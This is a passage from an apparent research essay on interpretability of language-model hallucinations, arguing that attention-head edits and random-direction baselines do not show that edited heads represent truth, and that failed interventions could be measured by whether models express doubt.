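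The researchers then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Random sets now often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the effect of fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked equally well when edited alone, and probes had low accuracy on all five. The edits therefore changed the model's behavior without showing that the edited heads normally represent truth.

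This weakens what we can infer from steering a model toward or away from hallucinations. Random directions are a useful comparison, as in the study of known names, but they may be too easy to beat if researchers optimized only the direction they care about. It would be fairer to put as much effort into finding an effective edit where the probe performs poorly.

A failed intervention is also ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues called their error signal diagnostic and not causal because changing it didn't reliably correct the model. But a model could represent an error accurately and still have no correct answer to replace it with. In that case, it would be better to measure whether changing the signal makes the model more likely to express doubt or decline to answer, as intervening did for unknown names.
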